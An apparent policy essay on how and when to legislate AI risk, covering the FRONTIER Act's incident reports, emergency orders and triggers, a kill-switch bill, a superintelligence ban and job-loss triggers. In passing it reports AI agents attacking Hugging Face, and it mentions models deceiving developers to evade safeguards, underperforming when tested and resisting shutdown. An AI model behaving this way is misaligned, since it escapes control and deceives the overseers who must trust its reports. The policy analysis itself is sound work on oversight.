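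AI companies and governments could similarly learn about loss of control from small accidents, such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Job displacement may never produce an event as shocking as the thalidomide disaster, because employers reduce hiring one decision at a time.

Laws written in a crisis can also be poorly targeted. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the act had never authorised the bulk collection of Americans' phone records that officials had carried out for years.

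Legislators can also learn without a disaster. If the EU had finished its AI Act before ChatGPT came out, the Act might have had no rules for general-purpose models. One expert in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey on European AI policy, noted that many people considered the Act rushed and premature even after years of drafting. Another participant doubted that regulation always has to lag behind technology, because a law can also set out the values that new products should respect.

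### The political shift of autumn 2026

The autumn of 2026 was a partial test of whether waiting makes later laws stronger or weaker. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Jacob Coxon, a departing Anthropic researcher, warned that AI companies were building systems they wouldn't be able to control. Hindustan Times reported that dozens of lawmakers from both parties were promoting new rules for AI models. Representative Ro Khanna called for a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation. Senator Amy Klobuchar was working on a bill that would require developers to test their models with government experts, mainly for nuclear and biological threats.

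Judging by politics alone, the claim that companies become harder to regulate as they grow looks doubtful so far. Three and a half years after the 2023 pause letter, delay had not made Congress friendlier to the industry. Cruz, who had tried to stop the states from regulating AI a year earlier, said he hoped to make progress on Klobuchar's bill. "This is scary stuff," he said on television. Democrats then won both chambers in November.

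But none of this had led to a federal law on frontier AI by early December, nearly five months after the attack. Congress had passed the drug law only three months after the thalidomide story broke, when Kefauver had a bill ready and an agency already existed to enforce it. In 2026, lawmakers still disagreed about what to require and who should enforce it, and the president preferred voluntary measures.

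The new Congress doesn't meet until January, so it is too early to say the shift has failed. Still, nobody on the December panel predicted a comprehensive law within a year. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, expected hearings and proposals but no signed bill. Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress would act in that time either. He plans to reintroduce a safety bill in Utah that he withdrew earlier in 2026, which he can do because Congress hasn't barred the states from acting.

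## Ways to postpone only part of the law

Congress can settle some questions about AI now and leave others for later, and legislatures have several established ways of doing this.

| Design | Decided today | Left open | Who decides later | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | What companies must disclose | Any limit on what they do | The legislature, using the reports | Companies disclose little, or nobody acts on it |
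| Study commission | The question, the members and a deadline | Every rule | The legislature | Legislators ignore the recommendations |
| Trigger clause | A measurement and the rule that follows from it | Whether and when the rule applies | Nobody, if the trigger is automatic | The measurement misses the harm or gives a false alarm |
| Standby power | Who may act, and on what finding | Whether to act in a given case | An official | The official does nothing, or misuses the power |
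| Expiry date | A rule and the day it ends | Whether the rule continues | A later legislature | A useful rule lapses, or a bad one gets routine renewals |

### Ranking risks by urgency and consequence

One way to choose among these designs is to rank the risks first. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) rank them by urgency and consequences in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference. A risk is more urgent if it is already doing harm, spreads quickly, or leaves little time to intervene. Its consequences are greater if the harm would be widespread, lasting and hard to reverse.

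| | Limited, easily corrected | Widespread, hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Respond quickly and stop the spread | Test before deployment and keep the means to intervene |
| Less urgent | Manage routinely and review periodically | Monitor for a long time and adjust early |

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh place employment in the bottom right. They would track AI's effects on jobs by occupation and population group, then adjust training and support for people changing jobs. They place catastrophic risk in the top right, so they want tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and ways for people to take over a system or shut it down. For work that could lead towards superintelligence, they want developers to proceed cautiously until someone has shown that people can control it.

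Those who call catastrophic risk urgent acknowledge that its likelihood is uncertain and that the evidence comes mainly from tests and expert judgement. They can still call it urgent because there may be little time to intervene once a dangerous system is in use. This agrees with the option-value test, in which waiting has a serious drawback if a late rule prevents much less harm.

The case for postponing laws on job loss is weaker. Bank of Korea figures show that employment of people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of those jobs in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment of people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The bank couldn't isolate AI's effect, but if AI contributed much, help for people who left school in those years is already late.

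The scheme has no numerical thresholds, so a government could call any risk less urgent if it preferred not to act. The report's contributors include people from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, companies that would have to follow such rules. To turn "monitor and adjust early" into law, a legislature has to say who monitors, what they measure, and what result would require a change.

### The FRONTIER Act

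Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It combines reporting duties with a trigger and a standby power. The number of duties depends on a developer's size (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Developer | Threshold | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
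| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The yearly audit checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The verifier has to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, but only very large developers need a verifier. Daniel Parshall, founder of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, estimates that there are about five such developers (Parshall (2026), *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*).

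The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lets the verifiers and the official who licenses them largely decide how safe a model must be. It defines safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits but had a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the model's safeguards would be acceptable under a literal reading, although many people would refuse that gamble.

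The duties would also begin at different times. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027:

- by late December 2027, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have to issue the main rules and open a channel for incident reports;
- by July 2028, large developers would have to register, publish their frameworks and hire auditors;
- one year after the under secretary licensed the first verifier with capacity to take on the work, very large developers would have to hire one.

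If that first licence came in July 2028, companies would have until July 2029 to hire a verifier, and the first assessment might not arrive until the end of that year. If no verifier ever got a licence, this duty would never begin. This rule is presumably there to avoid requiring companies to hire verifiers that don't exist, but an under secretary who disliked the duty could delay it by licensing nobody.

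### What an incident report would have done in July

Under the bill, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

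OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so its report would have been due by about 23 July. The law wouldn't have shortened the week it took OpenAI to trace the attack, because the 72-hour reporting deadline starts running only when the developer has grounds for suspicion. The bill also doesn't define "loss of control". Parshall thinks the phrase covers any escape from a test environment, but he wants Congress to say so.

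Parshall supports the bill, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office has quoted his praise for how quickly it was drafted. But he objects that the under secretary could receive reports without being able to investigate them. The bill gives no power to subpoena documents, and the reports need include little more than the date, the reason the event counts as an incident, and whether it involved internal use. The bill partly addresses this for the largest companies by letting the under secretary order an extra assessment after an incident and see the material behind it. That wouldn't help with smaller developers, or before any verifier had a licence.

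He also points out that the bill provides no general funding for the new office. The fees it would collect from large developers would cover only the cost of registration. An office without secure funding or clear powers may not last. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 under an executive order, did a useful investigation of a breach at Microsoft. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved the board in January 2025, while it was investigating another major attack. In contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is backed by a statute, has subpoena power, and has existed for almost sixty years.

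Congress can ask for reports without a law. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. Reports would arrive sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but a company can decline the request without paying a fine.

### The commerce secretary's emergency order

The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. An order would work like this:

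1. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could also act on other information.
2. The secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless there isn't time.
3. To continue after that, the secretary must set out in writing the facts and reasons for finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding.
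4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
5. The secretary must lift the order when the developer meets its conditions or the risk passes.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes. The secretary could also restrict a model that a company used only internally, which matters because developers use their newest models before selling them.

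The Hugging Face attack itself did not come close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The secretary would have had to show that the same model might soon cause harm on that scale, which would have been difficult in a few days with so little information.

The bill doesn't require the secretary to act, even after a verifier's warning. It also makes this procedure the only way any federal official can restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so if the secretary refused, no other agency could act on the same grounds. A standby power therefore depends heavily on who holds it, and Trump, who opposes binding AI safety rules, appoints the commerce secretary until January 2029.

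The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would make an emergency order easier to carry out. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would require developers to maintain a technical means of shutting down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Developers would have to build the shutdown mechanism in advance, even though the government might never need it.

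### From one national standard to a federal minimum

The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed this clause at the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still have protected minors, regulated how people use AI, and set rules for their own AI purchases.

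This was narrower than the bill's June discussion draft, which would have blocked state laws on AI development generally for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against that freeze. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But the narrower clause had no expiry date. Parshall noticed another problem. If a court struck down the federal transparency duties, the ban on state duties might survive.

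The original clause would have blocked most of Doug Fiefia's Utah bill, for example, because the bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Its requirement for a child protection plan would probably have survived.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but states could keep those that protect people more. This was a substantial change, since in July she had praised the bill for giving developers "a single, clear national standard". Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not published the full text by late November, and Obernolte hasn't agreed to her changes.

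A federal minimum makes partial postponement safer because Congress could pass modest duties now, let California try stricter ones, and copy those that work. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which the industry wanted preemption to prevent. Alan Butler of EPIC told the December panel that Congress could reduce those differences by matching the strongest state protections (Keith).

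The revision also needs a way to decide which of two laws is more protective. Suppose a state gives developers 48 hours to report an incident but doesn't cover cases where a model deceives its developer. The state's deadline is stricter than the federal one, but its coverage is narrower. The state's deadline survives if a court compares each provision separately, but the answer is much less clear if the court compares the laws as a whole.

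Obernolte told a conference in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders–Casar bill would postpone less. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until the new department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

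The two bills differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. The FRONTIER Act lets a company continue developing a model unless the commerce secretary stops it, while the Sanders–Casar bill requires the company to get the department's permission before continuing. An understaffed or hostile administration would therefore leave a dangerous model running under the FRONTIER Act and keep a useful model off the market under the Sanders–Casar bill.

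The choice between these approaches depends partly on which mistake is easier to correct. If a pause delays a medical discovery by a year, people can die as a result, but the government can still lift the pause. It may be unable to undo a loss of control over AI. This is a reason to prefer the Sanders–Casar approach for systems that could escape control, but a weak reason to pause every model above a threshold, since most of those models may be harmless.

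Superintelligence is also difficult to define. In the *Los Angeles Times* account, it means a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Crowell & Moring lists more specific criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission, and keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. Existing models have sped up research and broken into computers. The ban might therefore cover models people use today if one such ability were enough, but if a system needed all of them, officials might not recognise superintelligence until it was resisting shutdown.

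The bill is unlikely to pass, and a ban in one country could move the work elsewhere. Sanders accepts that the United States would need an agreement with China, which he compares to Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. Inspectors would have more trouble finding a training run in an ordinary data centre than counting missiles.

### If-then commitments for AGI risk

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a way for people to agree on future limits without agreeing on when they will need them. He set it out in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2024. He disclosed that his wife is president of Anthropic, which had already adopted such a policy.

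An if-then commitment names a dangerous capability and the safeguards that must accompany it. For example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, then its developer must make sure users can't easily get that help. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model. The limit applies only once a model has the capability, so someone who thinks that is decades away gives up little by agreeing to it, while someone who expects it next year would still be protected then.

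Karnofsky wrote mainly about voluntary commitments, but a legislature could make them binding. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by requiring large developers to publish the risk thresholds they use. Developers would choose their own thresholds, subject to minimum federal requirements, so a company could still set one it didn't expect to reach.

A trigger also has to leave time for safeguards. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at capability level L, capability doubles every d months, and m months can pass between one test and the moment when new safeguards are in place. The highest safe trigger is:

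trigger = L / 2^(m/d)

Suppose that danger begins when a model can do tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours. Testers check every six months, the longest gap the FRONTIER Act allows between verifiers' reports, and putting safeguards in place takes another three months. If capability doubles every four months, it can grow almost fivefold in those nine months, so the trigger has to be set at about 34 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so in this example the test would become unreliable before the model reached the trigger.

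A legislature can deal with this by requiring safeguards once a developer's tests can no longer rule out that a model is dangerous, rather than waiting for proof that it is. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it adopted stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It hadn't established that the model could give serious help to someone making biological weapons, but it couldn't rule that out.

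This approach will sometimes burden harmless models. It also gives developers a reason to build better tests, since a better test might exempt their models.

A model can also cross a threshold before anyone notices. Its developer may use it internally for months, or users may discover an ability after release by giving it better tools. The model might also perform worse when it recognises a test. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers send the government summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, but this helps only if the developer has found the risk.

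The FRONTIER Act uses training computation to decide which developers to cover, but the under secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, not lower it. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds, a developer could build an equally capable model with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations and have no duties under the bill. Parshall wants officials to be able to lower the threshold. This seems right, though a company near the threshold could reasonably ask for notice before it changed.

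### A trigger for job losses

The government has published unemployment figures every month for decades, which gives them a big advantage over AI capability tests. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed using them to send people money automatically at the start of a recession, without waiting for Congress to debate it. Economists now call her trigger the Sahm rule.

Let u(t) be the national unemployment rate in month t. The rule first averages three months:

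ū(t) = [u(t) + u(t−1) + u(t−2)] / 3

It then compares that average with the lowest such average of the previous 12 months. Payments begin when:

ū(t) − min[ū(t−1), …, ū(t−12)] ≥ 0.5 percentage points

Suppose the lowest three-month average unemployment rate of the past year was 4.1 percent, and the rates in the last three months were 4.4, 4.6 and 4.8 percent. The latest average is 4.6 percent, 0.5 percentage points above the low, so payments begin. If the last three monthly rates had been 4.3, 4.4 and 4.6 percent, the difference would have been only 0.33 points and payments would not have begun.

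The rule would have identified past American recessions early, but it can give false alarms. It gave one in mid-2024, partly because immigration had increased the number of people looking for work. Payments after a false alarm cost money, but they do much less damage than a needless ban.

The Sahm rule is more likely to miss harm from AI than to exaggerate it. The earlier rough calculation showed national unemployment rising by 0.9 percentage points if everyone missing from young people's AI-exposed jobs became unemployed. Spread evenly over the 43 months to June 2026, that rise would have been about 0.02 points a month. Because the rule compares current unemployment only with the past year's, its measure would have stayed at about 0.25 points, half the threshold.

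Because the measure compares unemployment with the past year, it can miss a slow loss of jobs. If unemployment rises by just under 0.042 points a month, the measure never reaches 0.5. After five years, unemployment would be almost 2.5 points higher and the payments would still not have begun.

Congress could instead base the trigger on unemployment among young workers, but that rate is less precise. People aged 22 to 25 make up about 8 percent of the labour force, so the random error in their unemployment rate is at least three and a half times as large as in the national rate. The trigger would have to average the rate over a longer period, perhaps a full year, so it would respond later.

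The trigger would also have to measure the right thing. In the payroll data, young people's employment fell by 11 percent in exposed jobs and grew by 10 percent in the others, for a combined fall of only about 2 percent. A trigger based on total youth employment would hardly register that many young people had lost access to a whole class of jobs. That might be acceptable if the trigger were for a payment to people without work, but a trigger for a tax on automation would need figures by age and occupation, as well as some evidence that AI was responsible.

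The United States already has a permanent trigger for longer unemployment benefits, which Congress created in 1970. It depends partly on how a state's unemployment compares with the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that some states no longer met this condition, and Congress let them look back three years instead. The basic version of the trigger counts only people who receive unemployment benefits, so it misses graduates who have never qualified for them.

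Because of these defects, triggers need careful design, with a fixed starting level as well as a comparison with recent months. But general income support is useful even if a trigger misjudges the cause, so the defects aren't a good reason to wait for Congress to respond case by case.

### Commissions on automation, then and now

Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner would begin with a study. Their Economy of the Future Commission Act would set up a commission to identify what Congress could do for workers as AI changes the job market.

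Congress tried this in 1964, when many Americans feared that computers and automated factories would cause mass unemployment. It created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose 14 members included the economist Robert Solow and the heads of IBM and the car workers' union. The commission reported in early 1966 that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It blamed high unemployment mainly on weak demand, and thought that machines largely determined who lost their jobs.

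The commission still wanted the government to help those people. It recommended a guaranteed minimum income, public jobs for people who couldn't find other work, two more years of free education after high school, and a computerised system for matching people to vacancies.

By then, unemployment had fallen below 4 percent and the political pressure had gone. Congress did not adopt the main proposals. The House passed a version of a guaranteed income under President Nixon in 1970, but the Senate did not pass it. Congress paid for public jobs during the 1970s and later ended that programme.

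The commission diagnosed the economy correctly, which gave Congress good reason not to restrict automation. But it did not leave workers much better prepared for later job losses, such as those that followed Chinese imports. A new commission could fail in the same way if it reported during a good year for jobs. It could also repeat work that Congress already has, including the House task force's 89 recommendations from 2024.

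A commission has more influence if its proposals take effect unless Congress rejects them. In 1990, Congress created a commission to recommend which military bases to close. Once the president approved the list, the closures would go ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list. This let members avoid voting to close bases in their own districts. A commission on AI and jobs could propose changes to unemployment benefits under the same rule, though members might resist giving up control of spending.

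Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, would have the energy secretary study advanced AI through a testing programme and recommend a permanent system of federal oversight within 360 days. The options requested in the U.S. Senate text include nationalising AI development if superintelligence seems likely. The bill sets a deadline and would produce new evidence, but Congress could ignore the recommendation. The bill would initially cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the secretary couldn't change that definition unless Congress passed a joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Congress would keep control of the definition, but correcting an outdated number might take years.

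### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes an early mistake easier to undo, because legislators don't have to assemble a majority for repeal. Its effect on a bargain depends on which part expires. If safety duties expire, companies that dislike them can simply oppose renewal. If a ban on state laws expires, those companies need a new agreement to keep it, which gives them a reason to accept stronger federal duties.

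The June discussion draft took the second approach by limiting the freeze to three years. That is still a long time for a state that discovers a new danger in the first month. The freeze would have ended whether or not Congress had put adequate federal rules in place, which was reasonable because states could then have acted again.

Useful laws can lapse too, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did in 2022. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that objections to a federal cybersecurity agency have contributed to the delay in long-term renewal of a 2015 law that helps companies share information about cyberattacks. An AI incident-reporting law could easily get caught in a similar dispute.

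Congress could reduce that danger by having different parts of a law last for different lengths of time. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection could be permanent, because they cost relatively little and help people judge the other rules. A costly licence requirement or a ban on state laws could expire after a few years unless Congress voted to keep it. An independent review due a year before the expiry date would give members time to amend the rule, instead of having to either renew it unchanged or lose it.
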